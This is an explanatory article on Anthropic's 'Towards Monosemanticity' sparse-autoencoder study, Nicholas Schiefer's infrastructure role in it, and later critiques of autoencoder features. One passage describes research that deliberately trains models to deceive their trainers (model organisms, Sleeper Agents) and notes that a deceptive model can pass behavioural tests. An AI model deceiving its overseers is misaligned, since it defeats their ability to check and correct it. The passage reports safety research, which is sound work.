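# Nicholas Schiefer and "Towards Monosemanticity": finding readable features in a one-layer transformer

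## The problem before October 2023, and Schiefer's part in the project

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recorded the internal activity of a very small language model on billions of pieces of text, and broke that activity into thousands of components that people could interpret more easily than the model's own units. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by working out what its internal parts do. Nicholas Schiefer, one of the paper's 24 listed authors, had a supporting role. According to The Org's profile *Nicholas Schiefer*, Schiefer worked on iCloud at Apple and then as a research assistant at MIT before joining Anthropic in May 2022. Schiefer is better known for research on models that experimenters deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

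### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. The model in the paper is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through one or more blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately, using many units called neurons.

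Anthropic's model had one block. Its MLP layer turned a vector of 128 numbers into 512, one for each neuron. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative, a rule called ReLU. The output is the neuron's activation on a given token, and the neuron "fires" when it is above zero.

Most neurons in language models are hard to interpret by collecting the tokens on which they fire and looking for what those tokens have in common. One neuron in Anthropic's small model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers found neurons that detect curves, but also one that fires on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and one that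 responds to a single thing monosemantic. When a polysemantic neuron is active, an observer doesn't know which of its meanings applies.

Researchers can't get around this by studying the whole layer at once. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 512 neurons would have 2^512 possible patterns, a number with 155 digits. Bricken and colleagues see no way to survey that many patterns unless the layer can be split into parts that make sense separately, and neurons turned out not to be such parts.

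### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation for why a network would mix up Korean and HTTP requests. Under this hypothesis, the network keeps track of many properties of the text, called features, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses the nearly perpendicular ones can represent more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too.

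An example with two features and a single number shows how this can be worthwhile. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Replacing any negative value of h with zero gives x₁, and doing the same with −h gives x₂. These readings are wrong only when both features are present. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, that happens on one token in ten thousand, so the network can store two features in one number and rarely misread them.

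Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can learn to do this through training alone. They generated artificial data from features they had chosen, and trained a small network to compress those features into fewer numbers and then recover them. The network computed h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features, two hidden numbers and data in which the features were usually present, it kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, it packed in more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one above. A version without the ReLU never did this, however sparse the data. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence came from tiny networks trained on synthetic data. They expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the geometric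 patterns would.

Schiefer had a larger part in *Toy Models* than in the 2023 paper, and is listed as one of its five core research contributors. With Nelson Elhage, Schiefer discovered the regular geometric arrangements that features form when all of them are equally important, and with Dawn Drain clarified the link to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. This link limits superposition, because if each of n features is present with probability p, recovering them takes at least on the order of n·p·log(1/p) dimensions. Ignoring the unspecified constant factor, that allows about 22 features per dimension when p is one in a hundred and about 145 when p is one in a thousand. Sparsity therefore matters a great deal, and many features of language are very sparse. *Toy Models* uses its own authors as an example, since language models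 can give information about several of them even though their names presumably make up much less than one token in a million.

### Three remedies, and why one of them failed

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because such a list would support general claims about the model's behaviour, for instance that the features to do with deception play no part in certain computations. They proposed three ways to get one:

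- Train models that have no superposition, so that each feature has its own neuron.
- Leave the model alone and work out the feature directions afterwards. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning: finding a set of directions such that each data point is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.
- Combine the two, by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding what remains.

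Training models without superposition looked like the cleanest option. In the toy models, a penalty on neuron activity was enough to remove superposition, but it also raised the loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce). Elhage and colleagues expected the same tradeoff in real models, with a large drop in performance.

Schiefer next worked on training networks whose neurons each respond to a single feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were present at a time. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if, when the features were presented one by one, more than 99.9 per cent of its total response came from a single feature. By changing only the learning rate (the size of the training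 steps), they got networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the best of these runs, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron silent until its input is strong, so the team tried starting training with all biases near −1. This reliably led to monosemantic solutions.

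That result suggested that a network might be made monosemantic without increasing its loss, but the task was artificial and the network had twice as many neurons as there were features, which a real language model presumably doesn't. A year later, Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer, reported that follow-up work on more realistic tasks had undercut the result, since the equal losses seemed to be specific to the task chosen.

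The 2023 team also found a deeper objection when Brian Chen, one of its core members, trained models in which neurons typically fired alone. These models had no superposition, since no feature was spread over a combination of neurons, but their neurons were still polysemantic. Chen then produced a counterexample small enough to work through by hand.

In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally likely, and each determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the data.

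If the neuron fires only on A, it is on a quarter of the time. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. When it is off, the model can only assign equal probability to the other three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82.

If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off. The loss is therefore always ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower than the loss with a monosemantic neuron.

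The reason is that an on/off signal carries the most information when it splits the cases evenly. With no neuron, the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. Firing on A alone lowers it by 0.56, and firing on A and B lowers it by 0.69, the most one on/off signal can. The result depends on how common the features are. If A made up half the data and the other three shared the rest equally, the monosemantic neuron, firing on A alone, would have the lower loss, 0.55 against 0.61 for A and B together. I don't think this makes the approach workable, because few features of language are anywhere near that common.

 

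When features are rare, a model does better by having them share neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly, and they gave up on building a monosemantic language model.

### Why a sparse autoencoder

That left dictionary learning on an already trained model. Recovering the strengths of several thousand features from the 512 numbers in each data point is like solving 512 equations in thousands of unknowns. There are many solutions, and the task is feasible only if one looks for a sparse solution, in which nearly all the features are zero. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

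Mathematicians and neuroscientists have developed good approximate methods for dictionary learning, most of which search step by step for the best combination of directions. The Anthropic team tried several and had trouble with overfitting. It settled on a simpler tool, the sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while a penalty keeps most of its hidden units at zero. Each hidden unit serves as a candidate feature. "Towards Monosemanticity" calls this a "weak" dictionary learning algorithm, and the team chose a weak one deliberately.

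The team used a sparse autoencoder partly because it trains like any other neural network, so they could run it on 8 billion activation vectors. More data gave features that looked sharper to the people inspecting them, and a rare feature may not show up at all in a small sample.

The other reason for using a sparse autoencoder is that a more powerful search algorithm might find faint patterns in the activations that are real but that the model itself could not detect or use. A sparse autoencoder reads off features with one multiplication and one threshold, much as an MLP layer does, so it should be able to recover roughly what the model can. The argument is plausible, but "Towards Monosemanticity" raises it as a concern without a measurement to support it. Even a sparse autoencoder, because it is trained only on activations, can learn regularities of the text that play no part in the model's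 predictions, so the team had to check separately whether its features affected the output.

### Earlier and parallel work

Anthropic's team used an existing method. Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, but their dictionary had fewer directions than the space had dimensions, so it could not have separated all the features in superposition. The closer precedent is a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, who took up the dictionary learning proposal in *Toy Models*. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside that paper, the three report that they built a dataset from known artificial features and trained a sparse autoencoder on it, which recovered the features almost exactly. Their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive. They thought this might be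 because the autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.

Bricken and colleagues credit the earlier work of Sharkey's group for focusing on dictionary learning and "especially the sparse autoencoder approach" when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several options. At Anthropic, Trenton Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders and argued for them.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues were working along the same lines, and published in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic. They too found that the features were substantially more interpretable than neurons. A member of Cunningham's team later compared the two projects in detail. Cunningham's group had taken its lead from the Sharkey report. The member who wrote the comparison thought that Anthropic had done so too, but didn't know how directly the report had influenced Anthropic's team. The same writer believed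 that both groups were pleasantly surprised to learn of the other, and treated the overlap as a form of replication. The differences are large enough to make that worth something:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | custom model with 1 layer |
| Where the activations came from | mainly the residual stream, the running vector that passes from block to block | the MLP layer |
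| Autoencoder training data | 10 million tokens | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Hidden units that stopped firing | left alone | reset during training |

Anthropic used about 800 times as much data for its autoencoder as Cunningham's group did, but studied a simpler and less realistic model. Bricken and colleagues cite the work on multilayer transformers as a reason to think that their own findings were not limited to one-layer models.

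### What Schiefer did

Schiefer is the fourteenth listed author and is not among the five core contributors, who were Bricken, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Chen and Adam Jermyn. Tom Henighan led the project after taking it over from Tristan Hume. Shan Carter managed the team and Chris Olah gave general research guidance. Olah, Batson and Jermyn wrote most of the text, and all the other authors gave feedback and helped edit it.

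In the statement of contributions, Bricken and colleagues name Schiefer once, under automated interpretability. In this part of the project, Anthropic's model Claude 2 wrote explanations of features and then tried to predict activations from them. Bricken, Cem Anil, Carson Denison and Amanda Askell built the pipeline, which according to the statement was "only possible due to infrastructure contributions" by Tim Maxwell, Schiefer and Nicholas Joseph. Bricken and colleagues also thank Schiefer, with many others, in a passage of the acknowledgments about feedback and a "Feature Party" at which staff explored the features. The statement does not connect Schiefer with the design of the autoencoder or the analysis of its results, and he seems to have made no public comment on the paper.

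In August 2023, however, Schiefer, Evan Hubinger, Denison and Ethan Perez published a joint statement about interpretability in general in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, their proposal to create models with dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving their trainers, under controlled conditions. The name comes from biology, where a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that stands in for others. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger traced *Sleeper Agents*, the best known of these experiments, to the same agenda.

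The four authors wanted evidence about deception that behavioural tests couldn't give them, since a model that deceives well will pass those tests and look the same as an honest one. Interpretability might provide it by examining the model's internals, and they regarded this as the main alternative to their own plan, perhaps the only one. But they judged it "at least several years away from being ready to evaluate models for deception", and wanted evidence sooner. They also expected the two lines of work to help each other. If experimenters build deception into a model themselves, they know what an interpretability tool should find and can check whether it does. Researchers later ran this test.

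## The 2023 experiment: how the autoencoder worked and how its features were tested

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-block model, which had 512 MLP neurons, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. They chose this public collection of text over Anthropic's internal data so that others could reproduce the work. That is a lot of text for such a small model, and they hoped long training would give it cleaner features.

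A one-layer model takes little compute to train and probably has fewer features to find. A feature's effect on its output is also easy to calculate. After the MLP layer, the model only multiplies by fixed matrices and rescales the result (layer normalisation), so a feature that is twice as active changes the score of each possible next token by roughly twice as much. The researchers could multiply a feature's direction by those matrices to get its logit weights, which measure how much it raises or lowers each token's score. In a deeper model, later layers could change the effect in complicated ways. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that results from such a simple model are less certain to carry over to deeper ones.

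### The autoencoder

The autoencoder takes the 512 neuron activations on one token, which form a vector x, and computes:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here f is the list of feature activations, one for each of the m features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The encoder E is a matrix with m rows and 512 columns, and c is a list of m biases that set how strong the evidence for each feature must be before it becomes active. The decoder D is a matrix with 512 rows and m columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder subtracts the vector b from the input and adds it back at the end, so the features only need to describe how the input differs from this fixed baseline.

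Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the data:

loss = mean squared error between x and x̂ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, which would not make the activations sparser.

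Many autoencoders use the same weights for encoding and decoding. Bricken and colleagues let them differ, and found that when two features had similar directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart, which helped stop one feature from activating the other.

To get training data, the researchers ran the model on 40 million passages and saved the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each, 10 billion vectors in all. Training took one million steps with 8,192 vectors per step, so it used just over 8 billion vectors without repeating any. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features (one to 256 times the number of neurons) and did most of their analysis on A/1, which has 4,096 features.

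The researchers never found a single metric that showed whether a run had worked. One candidate, based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data, sometimes gave better scores to runs with hundreds of features active at once. Instead, they read the features, checked how often each one fired, measured the reconstruction error and tested the method on toy problems with known answers.

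### Features that stopped firing

Some features stop firing during training, so the team gave these dead features new starting points. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, it looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. For each one, it drew an input at random, favouring inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and gave the feature that input's direction. It also pointed the feature's encoder weights at the input, but at only a fifth of the usual length, so that the feature would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others.

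Even so, 168 of the features in A/1 did not fire on any of 100 million tokens. Another 292, the "ultralow density" cluster, fired on fewer than one token in a million and were almost never interpretable. The team excluded both groups from its later analysis, so its scores cover about 89 per cent of the features in A/1.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, found a much larger cluster when replicating the work on another one-layer model. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with the paper, Nanda reported that more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand. The encoder weights of these features nearly all pointed the same way, but their decoder directions did not. Retraining with a different random seed produced the same encoder direction, so Nanda suspected that this direction reflected a real property of the language model.

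Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered a more mundane explanation, as a preliminary finding. A few of the transformer's neurons are weakly active on nearly all text. Because the autoencoder subtracts b from every input, these neurons give the encoder nearly constant values, and a feature whose weights on them have the opposite sign to those values is constantly pushed towards zero. If a feature never learns a useful direction, training only makes it fire less, so it ends up with those weights and almost no others. On this account, the cluster is a failure of training in which the L1 penalty suppresses features before they learn to represent anything.

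### A feature for Arabic script

Feature A/1/3450 fires on Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. To measure how closely the feature follows the script, the team built a separate test that estimates log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)) for a string of text s. This value is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. It is easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps Arabic characters in known blocks.

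Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires, about 600 times its share of the data. The proportion of Arabic tokens rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. The feature does fire on other tokens, but usually weakly, and weak activations have little effect on the output.

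The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fired on all five. When a character is split into two tokens, A/1/3450 usually fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the script test was 0.74.

None of this shows that the model uses the feature. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's output, so a sensible effect on that output is independent evidence that the model does use it. Most of the logit weights of A/1/3450 are around zero, but a small group is far higher and consists mainly of weights for Arabic characters and fragments of them. When the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution from the MLP activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and improved only at predicting punctuation that other scripts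 share. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

No single neuron detects Arabic script the way this feature does. The team searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a coefficient of at least 0.1 in size. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would have seen almost no sign that the model represents Arabic script separately.

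The team ran similar checks on features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. All four features had close counterparts in a second model trained from a different random seed.

| Feature | Correlation with its test | Main source of disagreement | Most similar neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (A/1/2937) | 0.80 | the test misses sequences with spaces or punctuation | DNA is a tiny part of what it fires on |
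| Hebrew (A/1/416) | 0.55 | another feature covers the first token of split characters | the same mixed-language neuron as for Arabic |
| Base64 (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | the test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature | also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |

Bricken and colleagues picked these four features because they are easy to analyse. A list of characters is enough to define Arabic script or DNA, but not text about fantasy games, which another feature responds to. The four cases are good evidence that some features are specific and that the model uses them, but they can't show how common such features are.

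### Typical features

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random sample of features and neurons without being told which were which. Jermyn formed an interpretation of each one and scored the interpretation out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the logit weights fitted it and 3 for how specific it was.

Many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to only one thing when judged by the text that activates them most strongly. The team therefore divided the activation range of each feature and neuron into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn separately scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

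This is a very large gap, but it depends on the judgement of one person who helped to write the paper. The blinding may have done little to prevent bias, since an experienced rater can probably recognise a neuron by the unrelated topics it responds to.

To cover more features, the team used Claude 2, in the pipeline for which Schiefer helped to provide infrastructure. It adapted a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023:

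- Claude received 49 short examples with the feature's activations marked on a scale from 0 to 9. Ten of them had the feature's usual tokens in other contexts, to help Claude tell a feature for "the" in machine learning from a feature for "the" in general.
- From these examples, Claude wrote a brief explanation of the feature.
- In a new session, Claude received the explanation and 60 unseen examples of nine tokens each, and predicted the activation on every token.
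- The score was the rank correlation between these 540 predictions and the true activations.

Features scored significantly better than neurons. However, the 60 examples contained far more tokens on which the feature fired than ordinary text does. When the team reweighted the examples to match ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to how rarely the features fire. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000, even a very low false-alarm rate will produce far more false alarms than correct predictions. The reweighted score is therefore a poor way to compare features with neurons, but the drop also suggests that many of Claude's explanations were too loose to pick out a feature in ordinary text.

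A second test checked whether the same explanation could help Claude predict a feature's effect on the output. Claude judged which of 100 tokens could plausibly come next when the feature was active. Half were random and half were tokens that the feature strongly promoted. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time on average for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test excluded the ten most promoted tokens because Claude had seen them when it wrote the explanation, but their similarity to the next fifty, which were in the test, may still have helped it.

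### How much of the layer the features cover

Good scores for individual features don't show how much of the MLP layer's work they account for. To estimate this, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Let L be the model's normal loss, Lᵣ its loss with the reconstruction and L₀ its loss with the activations set to zero. Then:

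loss recovered = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

This was 79 per cent for A/1 and 94.5 per cent for A/5, the largest autoencoder, with 131,072 features.

In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages are overestimates. A model that has always had an MLP layer may do especially badly when the layer outputs nothing, which makes L₀ high and raises the percentage for any substitute. In informal experiments whose data they did not publish, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. So 79 per cent does not mean that researchers understand 79 per cent of what the layer does. The rest may also be harder to explain, because the team expects it to involve many features that each contribute very little.

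Some of the shortfall probably comes from the L1 penalty, which keeps some features at zero but also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. Anthropic later tried a penalty that levels off for strong activations. This recovered more of the loss for the same number of active features, but the features were much harder to interpret, and the most frequent ones fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

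### The control with shuffled weights

The features might also have come only from patterns in the text, rather than from anything the model had learned. To check, the team shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which kept the same numbers but destroyed the learned structure. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. This is expected because even a scrambled model gives each token its own vector, and some trace of that vector remains after the later steps. The other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code, and the team could not interpret them. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could explain.

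The automated activation scores gave the opposite result, with a higher median for the shuffled model than for A/1, as the team reported in the appendix. This was because the shuffled model had more single-token features, and they responded more exclusively to their one token, so an explanation as simple as "fires on the word 'file'" predicted their activations very well. Among the remaining features, A/1's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

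The trained model's features scored higher than the shuffled model's in human ratings and in the next-token test, where the shuffled model's features scored 50 per cent. That score was inevitable, because shuffling the output weights removes any connection between when a feature fires and what it promotes. The human ratings partly repeat the same evidence, because they include points for the logit weights. I think the control still supports the claim that A/1's features belong to the model, mainly through their effects on the output. A clear trigger is weak evidence, because a shuffled model's features can have one too.

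### Later tests on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several randomised versions. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. A Llama model then wrote explanations of the features and used them to judge whether each feature fired on the tokens marked in a passage.

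In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomised one. Heap and colleagues say the 2023 paper found that automated scores distinguished trained from random models. This is true of the next-token test but not of the activation scores, so their result is closer to Anthropic's than they suggest.

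However, features in the randomised models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score shows only that the features have triggers that are easy to describe, which can also be true of features from a network that has learned nothing. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their findings with results from a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, with the standard statistics of the time, found apparent responses to photographs of people.

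Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points. The explanations of the restricted features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The restriction was fairly loose, since it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which left up to 36 per cent of each direction's squared length free to change. When they fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction explained only 58 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type.

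Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more worrying for anyone who relies on reconstruction. The data contained 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

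The way researchers build the tests can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The site's test passages usually had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was 97.9 per cent accurate, while the language models that read the explanations were 83.8 per cent accurate. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and found little sign that the language models had used this shortcut. But a score of 83.8 per cent is not good evidence that an explanation is right if a rule that never reads it can score higher. Anthropic's nine-token examples may have contained a similar clue, since each seems to have consisted of a chosen token and the four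 tokens on either side of it.

Retraining the autoencoder and checking which features reappear seems to distinguish trained from random networks better than scoring explanations does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders from many random seeds, both on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Explanations could score highly for both networks. A large share of the features reappeared in nearly every run on the trained model, but very few did on the random copy.

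## Feature splitting, and whether there is one true set of features

The smallest autoencoder, A/0, has 512 features, and only one of them, A/0/45, is for base64. It seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A/1, with 4,096 features, has three base64 features. Anthropic's team tested one of these, A/1/2357, in detail. It misses some base64 text, which the other two seem to cover. A/2, with 16,384 features, has many more base64 features. Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" for the way one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one.

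Of the three features in A/1, A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on digits. Both promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. This is probably a side effect of tokenization. Adjacent digits usually become a single token, such as "89" rather than "8" followed by "9", so the token after a lone digit is usually not a digit, even in a random string.

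The third feature, A/1/1544, followed no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces. When the team decoded the strings that activated it most, they found stretches of ordinary text (ASCII, a set of English letters, digits and punctuation), which they did not find in the top strings for the other two features. The team had not expected a one-layer model to separate kinds of base64.

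Common words split too. A/0/341 fires mainly on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A/2 has narrower versions:

- one for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier"
- one for abstract algebra and topology, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup"
- one for gravitation and field theory, which promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime"

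A larger autoencoder, A/4, has over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues call these token-in-context features. To trace where they came from, the team linked features in autoencoders of different sizes whenever their activations were similar enough. Between one size and the next, features merged as well as split, so the links did not form a tree.

### The idealized set

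Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder with unlimited features would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters with similar directions, because they have similar effects on the output. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all promote a space followed by a capital letter. An autoencoder with too few features to separate a cluster would return one less precise feature that covers roughly the whole cluster.

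If this is right, choosing the number of features matters less than it seems to, and a small autoencoder can give a usable summary of a large model. The conjecture would also explain why some features in the smallest autoencoders fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features are odd because the model can learn what usually follows "P" without using its MLP layer. In larger autoencoders, the team found many "P" features, each with its own context and predictions, and the single-token feature looks like a coarse combination of them.

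The team itself worried that the L1 penalty, which favors fewer active features, might produce combined features even if the model represents their parts separately. For example, "the" in a physics text takes one active feature if there is a feature for that combination, but two if "the" and "physics" have separate features.

Bricken and colleagues argued, however, that the combination can be useful to the model. Separate features add to a token's score independently, so a "the" feature raises the score of "Lagrangian" by the same amount in a physics paper as in a recipe. To give "Lagrangian" an extra boost only after "the" in physics, the model needs something that responds to the combination. They thought this was probably part of the explanation, which leaves open how many of the hundred "the" features exist because of the penalty.

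"Towards Monosemanticity" also questions whether features are separate directions at all. Some might be continuous families, which the paper calls feature manifolds, in which case there might be no "correct number of features".

### Features with holes in them

In the team's view, a larger autoencoder splits a broad feature into accurate narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that it can also keep the broad feature but damage it.

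They first built artificial data from four known properties, each with its own direction, and trained an autoencoder with exactly four features. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that property 1 appeared only when property 0 did, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The feature for property 0 stopped firing whenever property 1 was present, and the feature for property 1 took on a direction that combined the directions of both properties.

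The L1 penalty favors this. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors for properties 0 and 1. When both properties are present, the input is u + v. Two separate features, each with activation 1, reproduce it with an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along (u + v)/√2 reproduces it with an activation of √2, so the penalty is lower, at about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect. Reconstruction would fail only if property 1 appeared alone, which never happens.

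Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they looked for it in Gemma-2-2B using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired there instead, about five times as strongly. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, but its stronger activation compensated for the small overlap. Removing this feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction, so the model was relying on that component.

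They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Anthropic's Arabic feature, which fails to fire on "al-", may be an early example. For someone monitoring a model for deception, an absorbed feature is worse than a split one, because several narrow features can be read together, but a broad feature that misses some cases looks reliable until someone checks one of them.

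The toy experiment also counts against the conjecture. The data had a true set of features and the autoencoder had exactly the right number of features to match it, but a different set scored better on the training objective. Adding more features might not help, since absorption increased with autoencoder size in Gemma.

### Missing features and compound features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

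To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked, and if it got worse, the feature duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where that feature was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.29 for the larger one.

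So a small autoencoder omits some features as well as merging others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in a much larger model: the number of features a dictionary needed to capture a concept depended on how common the concept was. This weakens the idea that a small dictionary represents the same concepts as the idealized set.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic units by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given explanations of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared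 with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2.

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. If the data contain three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine features such as "blue square", only one must be active, so the penalty favours the nine. Bricken and colleagues had the same worry about a feature for "the" in physics text.

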